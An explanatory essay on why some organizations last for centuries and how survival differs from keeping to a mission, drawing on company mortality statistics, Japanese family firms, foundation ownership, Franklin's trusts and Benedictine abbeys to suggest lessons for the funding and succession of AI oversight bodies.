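# What lets organizations survive for centuries, and what it implies for AI oversight bodies

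## How survival and loss of purpose are measured

Most organizations die within a few decades of their founding, but a small number of firms, monasteries, universities and treaty organizations have lasted for centuries. Economists, sociologists and historians have proposed many explanations. Their work mixes the question of which arrangements keep an organization alive with the question of which keep it to its purpose. The answers can differ, because a protected income may keep an organization running for generations after it has stopped doing what the donor paid for.

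Survival and loss of purpose both matter for AI oversight bodies, the public and international bodies that test, assess or regulate advanced AI systems. These include AI safety institutes, which are government-backed technical bodies that evaluate advanced AI models, usually without power to regulate. The oldest institutes date from 2023, and governments have already renamed or redirected several. Because no one can yet observe how such a body fares over fifty years, the evidence has to come from older organizations of other kinds. Much of that evidence depends on how researchers count the organizations that have ceased to exist.

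### Four outcomes

*Social structure and organizations*, a 1965 chapter by the sociologist Stinchcombe, reprinted in 2000, defines an organization as a body that functions continuously and has relatively specific purposes. The definition includes political parties but excludes a committee to elect one candidate. It also excludes families, because they serve many purposes at once. This restriction matters for studying loss of purpose because a body without a fairly specific purpose has no definite purpose to lose.

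An organization survives if it continues to exist as a recognizable body, whatever it now does. Its mission is the purpose stated in its founding documents. Treating survival and mission separately gives four possible outcomes. An organization can survive and keep its mission, like the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which a treaty set up in 1875 and which still looks after the world's units of measurement. It can survive but drift from its mission. The Mercers' Company of London received its charter in 1394 as a guild of cloth merchants, but its members lost touch with the trade over the centuries, and it is now mainly a charity and a landlord. An organization can also close while another body continues its work, as when the International Refugee Organization closed in 1952 and the UN High Commissioner for Refugees carried on much of its work. Finally, both the organization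 and its work can end, as happened with the Warsaw Pact in 1991.

A simple count of survivors groups the Mercers with the Bureau because both still exist, and the refugee organization with the Warsaw Pact because both were dissolved. That grouping is almost useless to someone who cares about the work. A safety institute that closes after handing its testers and methods to a regulator has arguably done better than one that keeps its name and budget but spends the money promoting the industry.

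Mission drift is much harder to measure than survival, because it has no clear date, as an organization's death usually does. Drift is a lasting change in what an organization works for, without an open decision to end the old purpose. To establish it, a researcher needs the founding document, records of where money and staff time went over many years, and the minutes or statutes that would show whether anyone openly chose the change. If a parliament votes to give an agency a different job, the agency has not drifted, even if the decision was unwise. Founding documents are often vague enough to fit almost anything, so researchers can disagree about whether an organization has drifted. The statistics are therefore mostly about survival, and the evidence on drift comes mostly from case histories.

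### Hazard rates, half-lives and missing organizations

The basic quantity in survival statistics is the hazard rate, the chance that an organization still alive at the start of a year dies during it. Prieto, Sarabia and Calderín-Ojeda (2020), in *The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years*, worked with US census counts that make the idea concrete. Of 522,626 new business establishments alive in March 2011, 100,616 had closed a year later, a hazard of about 19%. Of those that came through, about 14% closed in the second year; by the fifth year the hazard was about 10%. (An establishment is a single place of work, so a chain that shuts one shop adds a death to the count.)

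If the hazard stays the same from year to year, the whole survival curve follows from the half-life, the time in which half of a group dies. If the half-life is 10 years, half the group is left after 10 years and a quarter after 20. After 100 years the group has halved ten times, so the chance of lasting that long is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. The chance of lasting 200 years is about one in a million.

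A body with a 10-year half-life has about a 6.7% risk of ending in any given year, which would not seem alarming at the time. To have an even chance of lasting a century, it would have to reduce that yearly risk to about 0.7%, roughly a tenth as much. Even with a 10-year half-life, a body has about an 81% chance of surviving its first three years, so the continued existence of an AI safety institute founded in 2023 is very weak evidence of its long-run prospects.

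Survivorship bias is the error of explaining survival by studying only survivors, when organizations that died may have had the same traits. *Deep-time organizations*, a study by Frederic Hanusch and Frank Biermann that Jehn summarized in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is vulnerable to this error. Hanusch and Biermann examined twelve very old organizations, each the oldest in its field, including Sweden's central bank and the Catholic Church. They identified twelve shared patterns, such as support from elites since the founding and close ties to a state. Jehn cautioned that another set of old organizations might have yielded other patterns. A more serious problem is that the study includes no organizations that died young for comparison. If nine in ten survivors had powerful patrons, but so did nine in ten organizations that died young, patronage would not explain why the survivors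 lasted. The patterns are still useful as hypotheses, but they need to be tested against organizations that failed.

The other mistake is to leave out organizations that are still alive when a study ends, because their full lifespans are unknown. Statisticians call these organizations "censored". The remedy is to count every year in which they were observed and assume nothing about the years after. Suppose ten bodies are founded on the same day and watched for ten years. Four die, at ages 2, 4, 6 and 8, and six survive. The average lifespan of the four that died is 5 years, which makes the group look fragile. But the ten bodies were observed for a total of 80 years (20 for the dead, 60 for the survivors), so the hazard is 4 deaths divided by 80 years, or 5% a year, and the half-life is nearly 14 years.

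### The listed-company study

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, applied these methods to 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born in the year it first reported sales in Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts, and as dead in the year it stopped reporting them.

Daepp and colleagues estimated a half-life of about 7 years when they used only companies whose whole listed life fell inside the period. Three methods that included the survivors gave between 10.5 and 11.9 years. "About a decade" is a fair summary, and it held across business sectors, but the difference between the estimates matters much more over a century. With a constant half-life of 7 years, about 1 company in 19,000 would reach its hundredth year, compared with about 1 in 330 if the half-life were 11.9 years.

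They found that the hazard was roughly constant with age, so a company that had been listed for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for ten. The exception was the first few years after listing, when fewer companies disappeared than a constant rate would imply.

Mergers and acquisitions made up 45% of the company deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation made up 8%. Another 15% of the companies had simply left the stock exchange, and 28% fell under "other". When one company buys another, the factories and staff often carry on under the new owner, so a large share of these deaths are more like the refugee organization's than the Warsaw Pact's. The 10-year figure measures how long a company lasts as a separate listed entity and is a poor guide to how long its work lasts. The nearest equivalent for a public body would be absorption into a larger ministry,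 which might preserve its work or suppress it.

The database also has a survivorship problem. It records almost no company deaths before 1975, probably because its compilers did not go back and add companies that had failed earlier. Daepp and colleagues repeated the analysis on the years from 1975 onward and got half-lives within two years of the original ones, which suggests that the missing failures did not distort the original estimates much.

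The result is harder to extend to centuries. Assuming a yearly hazard of 10%, somewhat higher than their better estimates, they calculated that of 100 million companies about 4,500 would reach 100 years and none would reach 200. They acknowledged that this is hard to reconcile with companies known to be several hundred years old, and mentioned Kongo Gumi, a Japanese builder reputedly founded in 578, which went into liquidation only in 2006. Their curves fitted well only when they allowed for a group of companies that had not died by the end of the period. So either the risk falls at great ages or a few companies have had an unusually low risk all along, and sixty years of data are not enough to tell which.

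### How risk changes with age

Researchers have long disagreed about whether organizations get safer as they age, and the answer affects where founders should put their effort. Protection in the early years matters most if the danger is concentrated then, but an organization needs some means of renewal if the danger builds up later.

Stinchcombe gave the classic argument that new organizations are especially likely to fail, which he called the liability of newness. People in a new organization have no settled routines, have to learn roles that nobody has performed before, and are often strangers to one another. They also have to win clients away from rivals those clients already know. These problems ease with time, so the risk of failure should start high and fall.

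Michael Hannan and John Freeman reached the same prediction through a different argument, which Singh and Lumsden (1990) describe in their review of the field, *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*. Hannan and Freeman argued that modern societies favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To manage that, an organization has to reproduce the same structure day after day, and it gets better at this with age. This makes older organizations less likely to die but also less able to change, a condition called structural inertia. On this view, populations of organizations change mainly by selection, as some organizations die and differently built ones replace them, and much less because individual organizations adapt. Inertia might even protect an organization's mission, provided the founders built the right structure to begin with.

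The hazard can fall with age even if no organization becomes safer, because the fragile ones die first. Imagine two groups of equal size, one of fragile organizations with a 20% risk of death each year and one of sturdy organizations with a 2% risk. The combined hazard is 11% in the first year. After ten years, most of the fragile organizations have died and the combined hazard is about 4%, though no organization's own risk has changed. Singh and Lumsden raised this objection and reported that Hannan still found risk falling with age in models that allowed for such hidden differences. They judged that most of the evidence favoured the liability of newness, but noted that the pattern varied between populations. If age appears to help only because fragile organizations die first, a badly designed agency gains nothing from waiting.

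The theory of obsolescence holds that organizations can also face a higher risk of death in old age. In *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos model an organization that depends on resources from an audience, which may include customers, political constituents or government agencies. The intrinsic appeal of what it offers is how well the offering fits what the audience currently wants. Its actual appeal is this intrinsic appeal multiplied by a fraction between 0 and 1, which rises as the organization gets better at dealing with its audience. Experience can therefore raise actual appeal towards the intrinsic level but never above it. If the audience's tastes change and an ageing organization can no longer follow, intrinsic appeal falls, and skill cannot make up the loss. Once the organization's share of the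 total appeal on offer is too low to cover its costs, it begins to use up its reserves and its risk of death rises, which can happen even if competition does not increase. Le Mens and colleagues tested a version of the model on American microbreweries and brewpubs and found obsolescence among the brewpubs.

A public body's audience includes whoever approves its budget. Following that audience's tastes can help the body survive, but when those tastes move away from the body's founding purpose, following them also causes drift.

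| Account | Young body | Old body |
|---|---|---|
| Liability of newness | High risk, while people learn their roles and win outside support | Lower risk |
| Structural inertia and selection | High risk, because its structure is not yet reliable; change is still fairly easy | Low risk, but change is hard |
| Obsolescence | Can still adapt; risk falls as it learns | Risk rises once its audience wants something else |
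| Constant risk | Same yearly risk as an old body | Same yearly risk as a young body |

The evidence for high early risk is good. Prieto and colleagues followed 35 yearly groups of US establishments, born from 1977 to 2011, through their first five years and found that the risk of closure fell as they aged, apart from a rise in the opening months of some years. Such figures probably understate the risk. In *"The liability of newness" revisited*, Yang and Aldrich (2017) pointed out that most studies start from registers of established firms and miss ventures that collapse before being registered. They used a survey that had screened 31,845 Americans in 2005 to find people just beginning to set up a business, and found a much higher early failure rate than previous research had. What founders did afterwards, such as raising more money and setting up routines, mattered more than most of their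 initial advantages.

This also partly explains the constant hazard among listed companies. Daepp and colleagues measured a company's age from its first reported sales in the database, not from its founding. By then a typical company had already survived its most dangerous years, and it had often just raised a large sum from investors. Other researchers had traced a "liability of adolescence" to this kind of early funding, with risk staying low while the money lasts, then peaking, then declining. A new agency with a guaranteed first budget could well follow the same pattern, in which case its survival in the early years would be a poor predictor of its survival after the money runs out.

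The evidence that risk rises in old age is weaker. Richmond and Roehner (2022) reported in *On the Mortality of Companies* that company mortality falls for 20 to 30 years and then rises roughly exponentially, as human mortality does. The evidence for the rise comes from 53 companies that were in London's FTSE 100 share index in 1984 and had left it by 2021. All 53 were dead, by a definition that again counted takeovers as deaths. A sample of only dead companies must show high mortality near its maximum age, because every company in it dies by then. Including the companies that were still in the index could change the curve substantially.

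*Paradise Lost* (Kitts, 2009) has better evidence, though from an unusual population, American communes between 1609 and 1965. It separates the age of each commune from the age of its template, the general design that it shared with others. The records of commune deaths strongly supported both maturation, which made a commune safer as it aged, and senescence, which made it more fragile. They also strongly supported a benefit from an older template, since familiar kinds of commune survived more easily than novel ones. The evidence that templates become obsolete was weaker. If the same holds for public bodies, the first AI safety institutes were at a disadvantage both because they were new and because no legislature or ministry had seen their design before.

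## Protected assets and the choice of heirs in long-lived firms

Mergers and acquisitions made up 45% of the company deaths that Daepp and colleagues counted, so a company whose owners cannot sell it avoids the most common way for listed companies to disappear. If that cut the yearly risk of disappearing by 45%, a half-life of 10 years would lengthen to about 18, and the chance of lasting a century would rise from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 45. The real gain would be smaller, since some of those companies were probably already close to bankruptcy when they were sold.

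Owners who cannot sell still have to keep the company solvent. Low debt helps because a lender can force a company to close after a bad year, while shareholders just go without a dividend. Reserves let a company keep operating through a longer downturn. A firm that normally breaks even and holds two years' costs in cash can lose a quarter of its revenue and carry on for eight years without cutting costs.

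Inheritance can also break up a private firm. If a founder divides the shares equally among four children and each of them does the same, sixteen grandchildren own about 6% each, and many would gain more from a sale than from dividends. Passing control to one heir avoids this, but the firm then depends on that heir's ability.

### Japan's old family firms

Japan has more very old firms than any other country. According to Hiragana Times' *The World's Oldest Company Is in Japan* (2026), about 49,000 Japanese companies are more than 100 years old. Japan for Sustainability's *Over 22,000 Japanese Companies Boast Histories of 100 Years or More* (2011) reported that the credit research company Teikoku Databank found 22,219 in 2010. Some of the increase must come from firms founded between 1910 and 1926, which have since passed 100 years, and some probably comes from differences between the databases.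 Only 1.6% of the firms in the 2010 count were listed on a stock exchange.

Counts of firms over 200 years old vary even more. Shinkin Central Bank's *千年企業の継続力* (2018), a report on thousand-year-old companies, gives provisional figures of 3,937 in Japan, 1,850 in Germany and 467 in Britain, which the researcher Toshio Goto compiled in 2011. But *세계 최장수 기업 곤고구미(金剛組)의 성립 배경에 관한 연구* (2016), a Korean study of the firm Kongō Gumi, gives a total of about 1,078 for the whole world. Japan probably does have the most, but the exact numbers depend heavily on which firms' founding dates a researcher accepts.

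The larger counts suggest that these firms faced a much lower risk of disappearing than North American listed companies. With a 10-year half-life, Japanese founders would have needed to start about 50 million firms for 49,000 to remain after a century. Japan's entire population in 1920 was about 56 million. With a 20-year half-life, 1.6 million firms would have been enough.

The reason for the lower risk is harder to establish. Most writers on old firms point to family ownership. In *企業の長期存続を可能にする関係構造*, a case study of a 300-year-old builder, Sone and Takahashi (2012) counted about 20 incorporated construction firms that descend from temple carpenters working before 1868. The founding families ran all of them. But families owned most businesses of that period, so the temple builders that failed were probably family firms too.

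### Kongo Gumi

The most famous of the temple builders is Kongo Gumi of Osaka, which tradition dates to 578. Prince Shotoku is said to have brought three carpenters that year from the Korean kingdom of Baekje to build Shitennoji, one of Japan's first Buddhist temples, and one of them, Shigemitsu Kongo, is said to have stayed to look after it. The evidence for the date is thin. The prince was about six years old in 578, and the Korean study found no mention of Kongo's arrival in the official histories, though the *Nihon Shoki*, an early chronicle, records a temple builder sent in 577. For most of its history Kongo Gumi was a household with a hereditary post at a temple, and the family did not turn it into a company until 1955.

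That post gave the family an unusually dependable client, since even disasters at the temple brought Kongo Gumi work. Lightning burned down Shitennoji's pagoda twice, a typhoon flattened it once and wars destroyed it three times, and Shinkin Central Bank describes successive heads of the family leading the rebuilding. When the Meiji government separated Shinto from Buddhism in 1868 and the temple lost much of its land, the firm began seeking commissions from other temples and shrines.

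The family was also willing to pass over the obvious heir. Herrera's *Building on Tradition* describes how the 32nd head, Yoshisada Kongo, gave way to a younger brother because the family judged his sons incapable. The 37th head killed himself during the depression of the 1930s, and his widow, Yoshie, took over. She kept the firm in business through the war by making coffins, and she separated management from carpentry. Her successor was a son-in-law who had taken the Kongo name.

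*The End of a 1,400-Year-Old Business* (2007) attributes the firm's end to heavy borrowing to invest in property during the 1980s bubble, followed by a sharp fall in demand from temples after 1998. By 2004 revenue was down 35%. Shinkin Central Bank puts more weight on the firm's move into ordinary concrete buildings, where competition drove down its margins. The two explanations are broadly compatible. Temple work had become less reliable, concrete construction earned too little to make up for it, and the firm had too much debt to wait for business to improve.

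In January 2006 the temple business and most of the staff moved to a new subsidiary of Takamatsu, a large construction group. The old company kept the property, changed its name and went bankrupt that July with debts of about ¥4 billion (roughly $35 million). The 2007 article gives $343 million, almost exactly ten times as much, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point.

Toshitaka Kongo, the son-in-law who had become the 39th head, later wished he had consulted his relatives more, as the family's precepts advised. No outside owner or lender stopped the borrowing in time. The custom of choosing able heirs had served the family for generations, but it did not limit what an heir could do with the firm's money.

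Kongo Gumi's age helped save it. Takamatsu's chairman said that letting the firm die would shame Osaka, and creditors agreed to write off part of its debt. A younger builder with the same accounts might well have closed. Under its new owners the firm made a profit of ¥20 million in its first year, according to IBSCDC's *Kongo Gumi*, and by 2018 it had returned almost entirely to temples and shrines, which had brought in about 80% of revenue in 2004. The family lost control after forty heads, but the firm was more focused on its founding mission after the takeover than before it.

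### Adopted heirs

Japanese business families commonly adopt a son-in-law as heir. Of the 80,790 adoptions registered in Japan in 2000, 98% were of adults. The typical adoptee is a man who agrees to take the family's name and carry it on in return for an inheritance. He often also marries a daughter of the family. Osamu Matsuda, a bank employee, was adopted into the Suzuki family and married one of its daughters in 1958, when he was 28. He took the name Osamu Suzuki and became president of Suzuki Motor twenty years later, the fourth adopted heir in a row to run it.

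Adopting an heir lets a family choose a successor from the whole population, where the ablest manager is almost certainly better than the ablest son. Hiring a stranger also widens the choice, but it creates an agency problem, the risk that people running an organization serve themselves and not its purpose. An adopted heir has the family's fortune and name to look after, which reduces that risk.

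In *Adoptive expectations*, Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues (2013) tested whether such heirs do better. They began with all 1,433 non-financial companies listed on Japanese stock exchanges between 1949 and 1970, of which 1,367 had enough data to follow from 1962 to 2000. They grouped sons-in-law with adopted sons, because almost all the adopted sons had married a daughter of the family, and compared them with blood heirs and with hired managers in firms where the family was still a large shareholder.

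Companies run by adopted heirs and sons-in-law earned an average return on assets of 5.8% a year, compared with 4.6% under blood heirs and 3.8% under hired managers. After adjusting for industry, year, size, age and debt, Mehrotra and colleagues still found a lead of about 0.6 percentage points over blood heirs and 0.9 over hired managers. Sales growth in the three groups was too similar to distinguish with confidence.

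A healthy firm might find it easier to attract a good son-in-law. To account for this, Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two years after each of 425 changes of control with the two years before.

| Who took control | Changes of control | Change in return on assets, compared with a hired manager |
|---|---|---|
| Blood heir | 242 | 0.8 points better |
| Adopted heir or son-in-law | 42 | 3.0 points better |
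| Hired manager, family keeps its shares | 81 | (baseline) |
| Outsiders, after the family sells | 60 | 1.2 points better |

The average return across all the companies was 4.6%, so a gain of 3 points is very large, but it rests on only 42 cases. Mehrotra and colleagues tried to rule out reverse causation by predicting the type of successor from facts the outgoing head could not easily control, such as whether he had a son, and the results mostly held up. In 22 of the 42 cases, the family had a biological son and passed him over. Those companies did no better or worse than those where the family had no son.

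Blood heirs also outperformed hired managers on most measures, whereas studies in other rich countries generally find that inherited control hurts performance. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the option of adopting an heir lets families pass over the weakest sons and frightens the others into working harder. That is plausible, but they did not test how much each effect contributes. If they are right, a rule that allows an expected successor to be replaced can be useful even when nobody invokes it.

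The study measured profits and provides little evidence about survival. Only 126 of the companies left the stock exchange between 1970 and 2000, or about 0.3% a year. That is perhaps a twentieth of the rate among North American listed companies, and it covers all the companies in the study, most of which had no founding family in control. Conditions in Japan in those decades, probably including the rarity of takeovers, kept listed companies going whoever was in charge.

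### Companies owned by foundations

A family can lose interest in its company or run out of heirs, adopted or otherwise. An industrial foundation replaces the family as owner. The founder irrevocably gives a controlling stake in the company to a foundation, a legal body with no owners or members, and writes a charter stating the foundation's purpose. The foundation's board then votes the shares, collects the dividends, and reinvests the money or gives it away.

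The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support Danish science, and left it his brewery. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk with about 28% of the capital but some 77% of the votes, because its shares carry extra voting rights. No bidder can buy either company without its foundation's consent.

These protections are less strict than they seem. Carlsberg's foundation had to own more than half of the company's capital until 2007, when it changed its charter to require only a majority of the votes. The next year, Carlsberg raised money from shareholders to help pay for a large British brewer. A foundation can also be an active owner. In 2025, the chair and independent directors of Novo Nordisk stepped down after a dispute with its foundation, which then elected its own chair to lead the company's board.

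The Danish economist Steen Thomsen has done much of the research on how foundation-owned companies fare. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), which he co-wrote, reported that Danish foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than others, carried less debt and survived longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote Danish research that put these companies' chance of surviving for 40 years at 60%, compared with 10% for other companies. If the chance of surviving each year stayed constant, those figures would imply half-lives of about 54 and 12 years, and about 28% of foundation-owned companies would reach a hundred, compared with about 1 in 300 of the others.

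The difference is too large to accept without knowing how the companies came to be in each group. Founders usually give a company away late in life, after it has done well for decades, and a company that fails in its third year never gets a foundation. Suppose foundation ownership has no effect, founders make the gift only when the company is 30 years old, and a researcher measures survival from the company's founding. All the foundation-owned companies will have reached 30. If they then fail at the ordinary rate, 56% of them will reach 40, compared with 10% of companies in general. That alone would produce almost all of the quoted gap.

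A fair test would measure survival from the date of the gift and compare each company with others of the same age, size and industry. Even then, a founder who worries about the next century may also have kept debt low and trained a good successor, so the test could attribute the effects of the founder's habits to the foundation. Thomsen's findings on stable ownership are easier to believe, since the legal form is designed to prevent a change of owner. The evidence that foundation ownership also makes a company less likely to fail is suggestive, and the 60% figure probably overstates the benefit.

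The agency problem also arises within the foundation itself. Nobody owns it, so no one has a personal fortune at stake if its board grows lazy. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark did better when there was more distance between the foundation's board and the company's managers, for example when different people sat on the foundation's and the company's boards. They took this as a sign that a foundation board with some distance behaves more like an owner.

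### The traits in *The Living Company*

*The Living Company* (1997), a well-known book by Arie de Geus, a former planner at the oil company Shell, also associates low debt with long survival. It drew on an internal Shell study of 27 large companies older than Shell. De Geus concluded that these companies shared four traits: they were sensitive to changes in the world around them, their people had a strong sense of belonging to the company, they tolerated experiments at the edges of the business, and they were cautious with money, keeping cash in hand and avoiding risky borrowing.

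Shell's planners studied only companies that had survived, so their study cannot show that dead companies lacked these traits. Most of the traits are also hard to judge without knowing the outcome. A company that changes its business looks sensitive to its environment if it prospers and reckless if it fails. Caution with money is the easiest trait to check because it shows up in the accounts.

In *拙稿「逆境期における長寿企業の生存戦略」の概要と舞台裏*, a talk on the survival strategies of old Japanese companies, Hayashi (2022) compared survivors with failures, which de Geus could not do. The comparison covered 7 listed companies that had lasted more than 300 years and 11 that had lasted at least 75 years and then gone bankrupt after the bubble burst. Hayashi scored each company on size, range of businesses, growth and safety (enough cash and similar assets to cover short-term debts), then looked for combinations of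 these that went with survival or failure.

Some companies with high liquidity survived and others went bankrupt. The soy sauce maker Kikkoman survived as a large, slow-growing company with plenty of liquid assets. The machinery trader Yuasa had few liquid assets but grew fast, and it also survived. The most telling comparison is between two groups of smaller companies that both had several lines of business and strong liquidity. One group was growing and survived, while the other grew slowly and went bankrupt. The survivors had changed their strategy at some point, but the failures had only spread into other mature industries.

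Cash in hand was neither necessary nor sufficient for survival in this sample. But the sample is small, and the combinations Hayashi found cover only about half of the pattern of survival and a third of the pattern of failure. Slow growth may also have been an early symptom of collapse rather than a cause. The result still counts against treating financial caution as a recipe for survival. Reserves give an organization time to adapt, but a company that does not use that time will fail later.

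Hayashi also pointed out that lists of survivors' traits tend to produce contradictory advice. Earlier research on old Japanese companies had concluded that they should pursue novelty and respect tradition, diversify and stick to their main business, and stay in the family and modernize their management. Research on Kongo Gumi also disagrees about diversification. According to Jehn's summary, avoiding diversification was one of the patterns that Hanusch and Biermann drew from their twelve very old organizations, but every combination that Hayashi linked to survival included a wide range of businesses.

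### Franklin's 200-year trusts

An endowment protects money more directly than family custom or cautious management can. It is property whose income supports an organization and whose capital nobody may freely spend or withdraw. This restriction matters a great deal over long periods. A fund that earns 4% a year after inflation can pay out 4% of its value each year indefinitely, but if its managers pay out 6% of the original sum each year, adjusted for inflation, the money runs out after 28 years.

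Benjamin Franklin tried to control an endowment for two centuries. In a 1789 addition to his will, he left £1,000 (about $4,400) each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship, and each borrower would repay a tenth of the loan every year. Franklin calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in a hundred years. Each city was then to spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century. He expected the fund to reach about £4 million by then, which the city and its state would divide.

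Franklin calculated the compound interest correctly, but his assumptions about borrowers did not hold. As factories replaced workshops, fewer young men served apprenticeships or wanted small loans to set up on their own. Boston's managers placed most of their fund with an insurance company instead of lending it. Philadelphia's managers kept lending for longer and had more trouble getting repaid. After the first century, Boston had about $390,000, two-thirds of what Franklin had expected, and used its share to found a technical school.

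When the trusts ended in 1990, Boston's fund held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Franklin had forecast about $18 million for each, at the exchange rate of his day. Prices had also risen more than tenfold since 1790, so each dollar bought less than a tenth of what it had then.

The two cities started with the same sum and the same instructions, but one finished with more than twice as much as the other. Franklin could set the date when the money became available, and the law kept officials from spending the capital early, but he could not control how well the managers would invest or whether there would still be apprentices. For long periods the Boston fund was little more than an investment account, its capital safe but its original purpose nearly lapsed.

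### What a public body can borrow from these firms

A public body can hold reserves if the law lets it keep unspent money from one year to the next. A reserve equal to a year's running costs would carry it through a late budget or a hostile minister's first attempt to cut off its funding. A full endowment is far more expensive. At a 4% payout, a body that costs $50 million a year would need $1.25 billion, and a legislature could still take the money back, as rulers once seized the property of monasteries. Franklin's bequest for apprentices shows that the terms of an endowment also need careful wording. An AI oversight body whose money could pay for only one kind of test would be unable to fund others once developers built systems that the test did not fit.

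Planned succession also transfers fairly well. The Japanese families watched a likely heir at work for years before handing over, considered outsiders, and were prepared to drop the expected candidate. A public body could appoint a deputy early, let the terms of the old and new heads overlap, and recruit from outside its own staff as well as within it. But the outgoing head should not choose the successor, as happens in the family firms. That works there because the family bears the loss from a bad choice, whereas an agency's mistakes fall on the public, so someone outside the agency has to make or confirm the appointment.

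The protection that private ownership gives a firm does not carry over to a public agency. The Kongo family and the Carlsberg Foundation could refuse to sell because a court would uphold their right to their shares. An agency's staff have no such right to the agency. The legislature that created it can merge, rename or close it without the consent of anyone but the people in power at the time.

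## A written rule, slow selection of members and inspection by peers

A monastery has no shareholders or heirs, and its monks cannot sell it and divide the proceeds, so it is safe from the takeovers and inheritance disputes that end many firms. It still has an agency problem, because an abbot who controls rich estates and answers to no owner can live very comfortably at the monastery's expense. Benedictine abbeys, which follow a rule that Benedict of Nursia wrote in sixth-century Italy, have more experience with this problem than almost any other organizations. Economists in Zurich have studied how the abbeys handle it.

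### How a Benedictine abbey governs itself

The Rule of St Benedict is a short book of instructions on prayer, work, discipline and the duties of an abbot. It leaves many practical matters to the abbot's judgement, so monks have applied it in very different countries and centuries without rewriting it. Each abbey also adds its own statutes. Monks can still ignore a written rule, but anyone who objects can point to the text.

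Becoming a full member of a Benedictine abbey takes about five years. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) describes four stages. A candidate first lives in the abbey for a few months, whatever his qualifications. He then spends a year as a novice, studying the Rule, scripture and church law while the monks judge whether he is suited to the life. Next he takes temporary vows for three years and studies or learns a trade. He can then take solemn vows, which bind him to the abbey for life, if the community approves him. Someone who mainly wants comfort or status has several chances to discover his mistake, and the monks have lived with him for years before they decide.

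Monks who take solemn vows also gain a vote. These full members, known as the convent, decide on admissions and large transactions, and they elect the abbot. He traditionally serves for life, though some abbeys now limit the term to 12 years. He nominates his own deputy, the prior, but the convent judges whether the nominee is eligible. An advisory council of elected monks and abbey officials debates contentious questions with the abbot and can overrule him only in a few cases. Responsibility therefore stays with one person, who has to go on living among the people who elected him. They have good reason to take the vote seriously because they cannot easily leave if the abbey declines.

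None of this helps if the abbot and the monks agree to enrich themselves together. The safeguard against that is an inspection called visitation. Every four or five years the congregation, an association of abbeys of the same order, usually in one region, sends monks from other abbeys to examine the finances, the discipline of the community and any abuse of authority.

The history of Engelberg, a Swiss abbey that dates from 1120, offers some evidence on the elections. *Back to the Future* (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010) sorts Engelberg's abbots into good and bad according to how historical chronicles describe them. Johann Strin, who took office in 1442, wasted the abbey's fortune and spent more time with women in Lucerne than in his monastery. He lasted eight years, close to the average of 7.5 for bad abbots. Good abbots held office for 19.4 years on average.

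Where the records are clear, outside powers had interfered in the elections of 7 of 11 bad abbots and 3 of 28 good ones. Before their election, 7 of 10 bad abbots had a poor or undistinguished record, compared with 2 of 31 good ones. The monks seem to have had useful information about the candidates and to have chosen better than outsiders did. But chroniclers may have been harsher on abbots who had to leave early, and outside powers may have stepped in mostly when the abbey was already in trouble. Eight years is also long enough for a bad abbot to ruin an abbey.

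### The lives and deaths of 133 abbeys

To find out how long such abbeys last, Rost and colleagues then gathered data on every Benedictine abbey for men that had ever existed in Bavaria (80), Baden-Württemberg (35) and German-speaking Switzerland (18). As of 2008, the 133 abbeys had lasted an average of 604 years.

Three adjustments reduced that average to 463 years. The first excluded the years before 1000, because a distinct Benedictine form of monastic life had not yet developed. This removed 250 years from the age of Disentis, a Swiss abbey that dates to about 750. The second ignored temporary closures, since a community can outlive the loss of its building. French troops closed Einsiedeln in 1798 and the monks returned in 1803, so it counts as one continuous organization. The third treated an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two organizations. The Bavarian abbey of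 Metten closed in 1803 and reopened in 1840, so it contributes two lifespans, of 646 and 167 years. Splitting abbeys like this produced 150 foundations.

| How the foundation ended | Foundations | Share | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still open | 25 | 17% | 287 so far |
| Closed by outside force | 79 | 53% | 568 |
| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 4% | 540 |
| Mismanagement (insolvency, poor discipline, too few recruits) | 20 | 13% | 387 |
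| Turned into another kind of organization | 11 | 7% | 313 |
| Control failure, including hostile takeover | 9 | 6% | 325 |

Rost and colleagues call the last three rows agency problems, which together account for 40 foundations, or about 26%. They infer from this low share and the long average life that Benedictine governance works.

The average of 463 years counts the 25 abbeys still open as if they had closed in 2007, although 19 of them were founded in 1834 or later. Dividing the 125 closures by the roughly 69,400 years that the 150 abbeys existed in total gives a risk of closure of 0.18% a year and a half-life of about 385 years. The risk of closure from agency problems alone is below 0.06% a year. Listed companies have a half-life of about a decade, so they disappear almost forty times as fast as these abbeys did.

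The first adjustment, counting from the year 1000, makes the abbeys look somewhat more durable than they were. It takes 250 years off Disentis, but it also removes 14 abbeys from the sample, most of which had closed by then. Those 14 had lasted only about 170 years on average. Even with them included, the abbeys would still be remarkably long-lived.

### Whether good governance explains it

The study has no comparison group of organizations with worse governance, so its main result could have other causes. Abbeys lived off endowments of land, and that income might have kept them going however they chose their abbots. The study's appendix allows a rough test. It lists 17 abbeys that became collegiate churches, whose priests could own private property and lived under looser rules. Rost and colleagues treat most of these conversions as failures of governance. Yet the collegiate churches lasted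 another 340 years on average, and the Reformation or later state seizures ended many of them. If a house with looser rules and similar endowments could also last for centuries, strict governance probably explains only part of the abbeys' long survival.

The abbeys' governance also changed over the period. Rome began requiring a three-year stage between the novitiate and solemn vows only in 1857, after most of the abbeys in the study had closed. In 1215 a church council ordered regional meetings of abbots and inspections of abbeys, but the Swiss abbeys did not form their congregation until 1602, and the Bavarian abbeys did not form theirs until 1684.

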